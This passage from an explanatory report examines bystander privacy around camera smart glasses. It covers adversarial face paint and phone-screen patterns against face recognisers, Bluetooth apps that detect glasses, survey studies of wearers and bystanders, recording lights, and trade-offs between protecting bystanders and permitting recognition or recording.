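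Face paint worked less well against stronger recognition models. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (*Adversarial Camouflage*, 2026) optimised coloured stripes and chevrons to work on anyone's face. They painted the patterns on 20 people's faces and took 1,120 photos from two distances, with the head in five positions. The table shows how often a recogniser correctly matched two photos of the same person. For the simulated column, an image generator drew the pattern on photos of other people.

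| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern, simulated | Best pattern, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (one of two versions) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| Average of ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The simulation greatly overstated the protection. A bystander's protection depends heavily on which model the person wearing the glasses uses, as the gap between the FaceNet and IResNet100 results shows. All three transformer models, a newer type of neural network, stayed above 90%.

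The test photos made recognition easy because they were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day. A blurred photo from smart glasses, compared with an old profile picture, would have a lower similarity score even without paint, so paint might push it below the threshold more often. Several participants reported that they couldn't unlock their phones while painted, which suggests that paint works better against a strict threshold.

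Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, used a phone screen instead of paint or paper. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth, displaying a pattern computed from their own portrait. A commercial face recognition camera failed to identify them in 48% of 125 trials with one version of the pattern and 56% of 125 with another. A pattern from an earlier fabric mask, shown on the same screen, prevented identification in 28%. The camera still detected a face, so this kind of pattern should not interfere with redaction.

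The method takes 10 minutes to an hour to generate the patterns, and the bystander must upload a portrait to a server. Few people would hold a phone to their mouth for a whole train journey. The camera in the tests was checking enrolled users, so the results don't give a success rate against a web-wide search for strangers.

As with cloaked photos, the glasses wearer can keep a picture of someone in face paint or a patch and run a better face recognition model on it later.

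### Apps that look for smart glasses

Bluetooth devices send short broadcasts called advertisements, which can include a number assigned to the manufacturer. Nearby Glasses, an Android app by the sociologist Yves Jeanrenaud, looks for the numbers of companies that make smart glasses. It had more than 100,000 downloads by August, according to *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026). AntiZuck is a similar iPhone app that costs $2.99. Zuckoff, another iPhone app, had about 5,000 users after a month, according to TNW's *A Polish developer built an app that detects nearby Meta smart glasses*.

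The range depends on how quickly the signal weakens. If *P* is its strength in decibels at 1 m and *T* is the weakest signal that triggers an alert, the range in metres is roughly

$$d = 10^{(P-T)/(10n)}$$

where *n* is about 2 in the open and higher indoors, because walls and bodies absorb the signal. Nearby Glasses sets *T* at −75 by default, as Help Net Security's *Android app uses Bluetooth signals to detect nearby smart glasses* reports. If *P* were −55, the range would be 10 m in the open and 4.6 m indoors with *n* = 3. Wilkins (2026), in *New App Detects the Radio Fingerprint of Smart Glasses*, gives the app's range as about 10–15 m outdoors and 3–10 m in crowded rooms.

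A more serious limit is that the glasses usually send no Bluetooth advertisements for a detector to pick up. In *Ban-Rays*, a log of attempts to build glasses that detect other glasses, the developer NullPxl found advertisements from Meta's Ray-Bans only as they were switched on or pairing, and sometimes when they came out of their case. Once connected, Bluetooth devices hop between channels in an agreed sequence, which a listener can't follow without having caught the start of the connection. virtual.reality.news reports that paired second-generation Ray-Ban Metas stop advertising entirely, so Nearby Glasses doesn't detect them.

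The apps may therefore give no alert where people most need one, such as when someone switches on their glasses at home and then walks into a café. *The Viral Smart Glasses-Sniffing App Is Informative, but Anticlimactic* (Pero, 2026) reports that AntiZuck recognised a pair of Ray-Bans, but concludes only that the app works "at least sometimes".

The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that no glasses are present. Suppose that smart glasses are present on one café visit in 50 and that the app detects one pair in five. Without an alert, the chance that glasses were there falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

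The number identifies a company rather than a product, so a Meta virtual reality headset can trigger a false alarm. AntiZuck gives a confidence level with each alert and states that it can't tell who is wearing the glasses, which direction the signal came from or whether the camera is recording. It also offers to show whether the same signal keeps returning, which could help someone who suspects a stalker. However, the Ray-Bans change their Bluetooth addresses, so it may be hard to tell one pair from another.

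TNW argues that Meta could not hide the identifiers without making the glasses harder to pair. But the glasses already send few advertisements once paired, so Meta could make the apps nearly useless without changing much.

### Looking for the lens

Like the BlindSpot room system, NullPxl also tried to find camera lenses by their reflections, shining infrared LEDs at a pair of Ray-Bans. NullPxl measured the reflected light with a single light sensor, because using a camera to detect cameras seemed to defeat the purpose. The signal was weak and inconsistent even at about 10 cm.

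Detecting a camera by the light its lens reflects gets much harder with distance. If the light spreads out both on the way to the lens and on the way back, the returning signal falls with the fourth power of distance. At 2 m it would be up to 160,000 times weaker than at 10 cm. A stronger light or a narrower beam would help, but the user would have to aim the light at strangers' eyes.

A phone's flashlight can reveal a hidden camera's lens in a dark room. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* treats this as useful but unreliable advice. A camera worn by a moving person in a lit café is much harder to find than a fixed one. Finding a lens also doesn't show whether the camera is on.

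### Effort, attention and the law

*Mind the Gap* considers special equipment impractical because bystanders have to carry it in case of an encounter. Painting a face took Borsukiewicz's team 5 to 10 minutes, and the paint protects only while it is on. An app takes less effort, but after an alert the user still has to find the person wearing the glasses and decide whether to object or leave.

Conspicuous gear can also work against the wearer. Wilber and colleagues point out that people remember distinctive faces more easily, so a painted face might evade software while drawing the attention of people nearby. People may also be more tempted to post a clip of someone in strange make-up. Wei, Yu and Zhao found that designers of inconspicuous patterns mostly argue that people won't notice them, without measuring whether they do.

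Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face usually gives simpler and stronger anonymity than paint, but some countries restrict face coverings. France bans clothing intended to conceal the face in public, and Switzerland introduced a similar national ban in 2025. Both make exceptions, including for health. Banks, examination halls and border checks may also require people to uncover their faces. The French ban probably doesn't cover a small forehead patch, but a guard may still ask someone to remove it.

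## What wearers and bystanders accept and use

For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed 31 customers in Seattle cafés in 2013 while a researcher sat nearby wearing mock camera glasses. Eleven of the 31 had not particularly noticed the glasses, although the team favoured people who had reacted to them or had probably seen them. Sixteen felt indifferent about being near such glasses, 12 felt negative and one felt positive, with six expressing more than one of these feelings. Some feared that others would recognise the people in a recording, including a foster parent concerned for the children in her care and a social services worker concerned for victims of domestic violence.

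Seventeen people wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, and seven preferred not to be asked or didn't care. Twelve wanted a device that would block recording and six did not. The other 13 gave no clear answer. Interest depended on factors such as the device's price and size, the effort of using it and whether a phone app could do the job instead. A dance student said she was short of money and would simply approach a wearer who bothered her.

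In *Your smart glasses' camera bothers me!* (2018), Koelle, Ananthanarayan and colleagues explored gestures for agreeing to a recording as well as for refusing one. Everyone who objects has to make a refusal gesture, whereas only people who are happy to appear have to make a gesture of agreement, and they are often facing the wearer already.

### What the two sides want

*Mind the Gap* surveyed 525 people in China, 293 as bystanders and 232 as wearers. Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses. The rest were potential users, recruited through enthusiast groups, brand communities and forums. Everyone judged six scenes, such as a travel video on a street, a hospital consultation and a workout in a gym.

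Wearers considered recording at least somewhat reasonable in every scene. The average rating was 5.9 out of 7 for the street and 4.2 for the gym. Bystanders' concern about their privacy averaged 5.1, while wearers' concern about affecting bystanders averaged 4.6.

The researchers also compared what bystanders expected with what wearers would offer, on ten kinds of information and protection. The gap was reliable across all the scenes for only two of them: information about how the wearer would share the recording, and asking for consent first. In the gym, these gaps were 1.04 and 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. These are moderate differences, though the researchers call the gap a "persistent chasm".

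Depending on the scene, 52–80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera and 26–51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. In a work meeting, 35% said they would put up with the recording, compared with 10–15% in most other scenes, perhaps because it is harder to object to a colleague or manager. These people were predicting their reactions just after reading an explanation of the glasses and their light. In the Seattle cafés, a third of the people had not noticed the glasses, so they could not have chosen to avoid the camera.

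Wearers who knew more about the glasses were less concerned about privacy, while bystanders' concern depended much less on familiarity. Using the glasses may make people less worried, but people who worry less may also be more likely to buy them. A single survey can't separate these two explanations.

In a small laboratory study, five pairs of people discussed a desert survival exercise while one person in each pair wore augmented-reality glasses from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Neuroscience News' *Smart Glasses, Dumb Etiquette?* reports that the glasses eased the wearers' anxiety, but their partners didn't know what was happening behind the lens and worried about unauthorised recording.

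### Whether people notice the light

The best measurements of whether people notice a recording light come from laptops. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, a 2015 experiment by Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 45% of participants noticed the webcam's light while working on the computer, but only 5% did while doing a task on paper in front of it. Adding on-screen symbols raised these figures to 93% and 59%. A laptop's light is close to its user and stays still, so a passer-by is probably less likely to notice a 2 mm lamp on a moving face. Someone talking to the wearer has a better chance, because they are looking at the wearer's face.

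A camera built into glasses is also hard to see. *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) showed 180 people a video from a passer-by's viewpoint, with either a camera built into glasses or a GoPro action camera. Of the 90 people in each group, 16% agreed that the glasses camera was easy to notice and 87% agreed for the GoPro. The glasses group was also slightly more uncomfortable with a camera recording them, or detecting them without saving any pictures.

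Brian X. Chen of The New York Times took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the recording light or confronted him, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*. He added that commenting on a stranger's glasses would be rude, so some people may have seen the light and kept quiet.

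Other bystanders see a light but don't understand it. Snap's Spectacles had a ring of LEDs that lit up during recording. In *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (Bipat, Bos and colleagues, 2019), one wearer said that in most clips with people in them, somebody was asking what the light was. The question gives the wearer a chance to explain, but by then the camera has recorded the person asking.

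The 15 wearers in a diary study by Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues (2024), *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, also considered the existing indicators ineffective, and thought the glasses looked too ordinary for people unfamiliar with the technology to notice it. In the Chinese survey, 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought a light was sufficient. Critics mainly complained that the light is too small, can't be seen in bright surroundings, means nothing to people who don't know the product, and is easy to cover.

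Sound was the most popular addition among bystanders, with 72% in favour, and 59% of wearers also supported it. Having wearers tell people themselves appealed to 60% of wearers but only 35% of bystanders. This option works well only if the wearer is considerate enough to do it.

A visible light doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Google Glass lit up while recording video, yet Corbett and colleagues recall that bars banned it and the public nicknamed its users "Glassholes".

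### How people rate the protections

In the second part of *Mind the Gap*, ten researchers and designers each met an experienced user of camera glasses to judge 12 protections from descriptions, pictures and mock-ups. They rated how well each would protect privacy on a scale of 1 to 7. The table shows four of them:

| Protection | Researchers | Users | Participants' objections |
|---|---|---|---|
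| Camera shuts off in sensitive places | 6.8 | 6.0 | Satellite positioning can't tell one floor from another |
| Software hides faces automatically | 5.6 | 5.4 | It drains the battery and may hide the wrong person |
| Glasses ask each bystander's phone for permission | 5.6 | 5.8 | It is unworkable in a crowd |
| Ring of lights around the camera | 3.9 | 5.7 | Daylight or a bit of tape defeats it |

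For public places, 80% of participants chose the ring of lights, and none of the ten users chose gestures. For gyms and changing rooms, 60–70% chose automatic shut-off. One user said that asking a hundred people at a tourist site would make them miss the moment they wanted to capture. At five seconds each, the requests would take more than eight minutes.

The participants had not tried the protections, and none took part only as a bystander. Lights may therefore have been popular for use in public partly because they require little of the wearer.

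*See Me If You Can* reports interviews with wearers and bystanders about a system that hides faces by default. Bystanders wanted stronger anonymisation than the system offered. Wearers valued the safeguards but found the result visually limiting, and wanted a version they could turn on when it mattered. That would let wearers decide whether to protect bystanders, and a hostile wearer would leave the protection off.

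Part of the resistance may come from fiddly controls. VisGuardian, a system by Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), hides people, documents, screens and other sensitive things in a home from the apps on smart glasses. The wearer selects one hidden object and can then reveal everything of the same type, everything equally sensitive or everything nearby. Revealing 12 objects in three groups therefore takes three selections instead of 12. In a simulated home, 24 people set permissions faster this way than with a privacy slider or separate controls for each object, and they preferred it.

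VisGuardian added 14 milliseconds of delay and used an extra 1.7% of the battery per hour, but ran at only four frames per second. Its detector scored 0.67 out of 1 on mean average precision, so it would leave some sensitive objects visible. A wearer could also reveal every person in the room with one choice, as quickly as protecting them. Zhang and colleagues designed VisGuardian to protect the household from untrustworthy apps, and the wearer controls a visiting friend's privacy.

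### The case for leaving faces visible or recognised

The strongest case for face recognition in glasses is that it could help people who can't recognise others unaided, including blind people, some people with dementia, and people with prosopagnosia, a condition that makes even familiar faces hard to identify. A blind person usually can't pick out a friend across a room until the friend speaks. Banning recognition from glasses would protect strangers but take away what may be these users' best tool in a noisy room.

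A maker can meet much of this need with a small gallery of people who have agreed to be in it, which also keeps false matches rare. The glasses would still have to compute an embedding for every stranger in view to check whether they are in the gallery, but could delete it immediately without sending it anywhere. Denning and colleagues suggested using the same matching to protect bystanders, with software that recognises the wearer's acquaintances and hides everybody else.

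BystandAR is poorly suited to blind wearers because it reveals a face only after the wearer has looked at it for long enough, and many blind people don't direct their eyes at the person they are talking to. The direction of the other person's voice would be a better cue. For some tasks, such as telling a blind wearer that someone is standing in front of them, the glasses only need to detect a face.

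Defences that let bystanders block recording can also obstruct journalism and hide evidence of wrongdoing. A police officer beating a protester could use a face-blurring gesture to avoid being identified. An employer who could disable cameras on the premises could stop staff from recording a locked fire exit. Denning and colleagues list self-protection, journalism and social justice among the reasons why someone may have a moral or legal right to record.

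Encrypted originals, like those SITARA keeps, meet part of this need because a court could order their release. But a reporter would have to wait for a third party's help, and the officer would be unlikely to consent. *Mind the Gap* proposes letting wearers override the protections in public while keeping automatic shut-off compulsory in places such as changing rooms. The override would help a man filming women on the street as much as it would help the witness.

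These two arguments justify different permissions. Someone who can't recognise faces needs a name for a moment but no saved picture. A witness needs a clear recording, and investigators can identify the people in it later. A maker could therefore let the glasses recognise enrolled friends in live images that they never save, and block face recognition on saved video. Neither argument requires glasses that can name any stranger. These limits would not prevent covert filming.

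### Who does the work

| System | What the bystander must do | What the wearer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Notice it, understand it and object | Leave it working and respect objections |
| Gesture | Notice the camera and signal in time | Accept hidden faces |
| Tag or registered preference | Prepare beforehand and usually carry a device | Accept hidden faces |
| Automatic hiding | Nothing | Accept lost faces and shorter battery life |
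| Consent on request | Register and answer requests | Wait for the answers |
| Shut-off by place | Nothing | Do without the camera there |

Participants in the Chinese interviews resented systems that leave bystanders to protect themselves. One glasses user objected that gestures meant "transferring the burden to the victim". Another thought it was better just to tell the wearer not to record. Objecting may work with a careless wearer, but early findings from the University of Sydney (2026) suggest that it often fails with a hostile one. In a subset of covertly filmed videos, the researchers classified about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, and many of the people filmed were visibly uneasy or trying to get away.

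Systems that need preparation also require effort now for an uncertain benefit. Suppose that 5% of people register a preference, 20% of glasses apply it and the matching works 90% of the time. The system then protects people in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.9%, of encounters. Few people have reason to register when so few glasses apply their preferences, and makers have little reason to support a system that hardly anyone uses.

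The detection app Nearby Glasses works without cooperation from glasses makers, but its downloads amount to a small fraction of the number of glasses Meta has sold. People do act when it is easy. For example, many Facebook users opted in to Face Recognition, a setting in an account they already had. Far more people would probably use a preference in their phone's ordinary settings than a separate tag or app, but this would still leave out small children and people without smartphones.

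Automatic protection avoids these problems by shifting the burden to the wearer, who is the maker's customer. One participant in the Chinese interviews said a display on the front of the glasses would look so bad that "I wouldn't buy it", and another would probably refuse glasses that stamped recordings with the owner's identity. A maker that protects bystanders well therefore risks losing sales to one that doesn't. A legal requirement on every maker would remove that disadvantage, and the public seems to support at least a modest one. In *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, a US survey by a consumer security site, 85% of adults favoured a law requiring glasses to show a visible indicator while recording.
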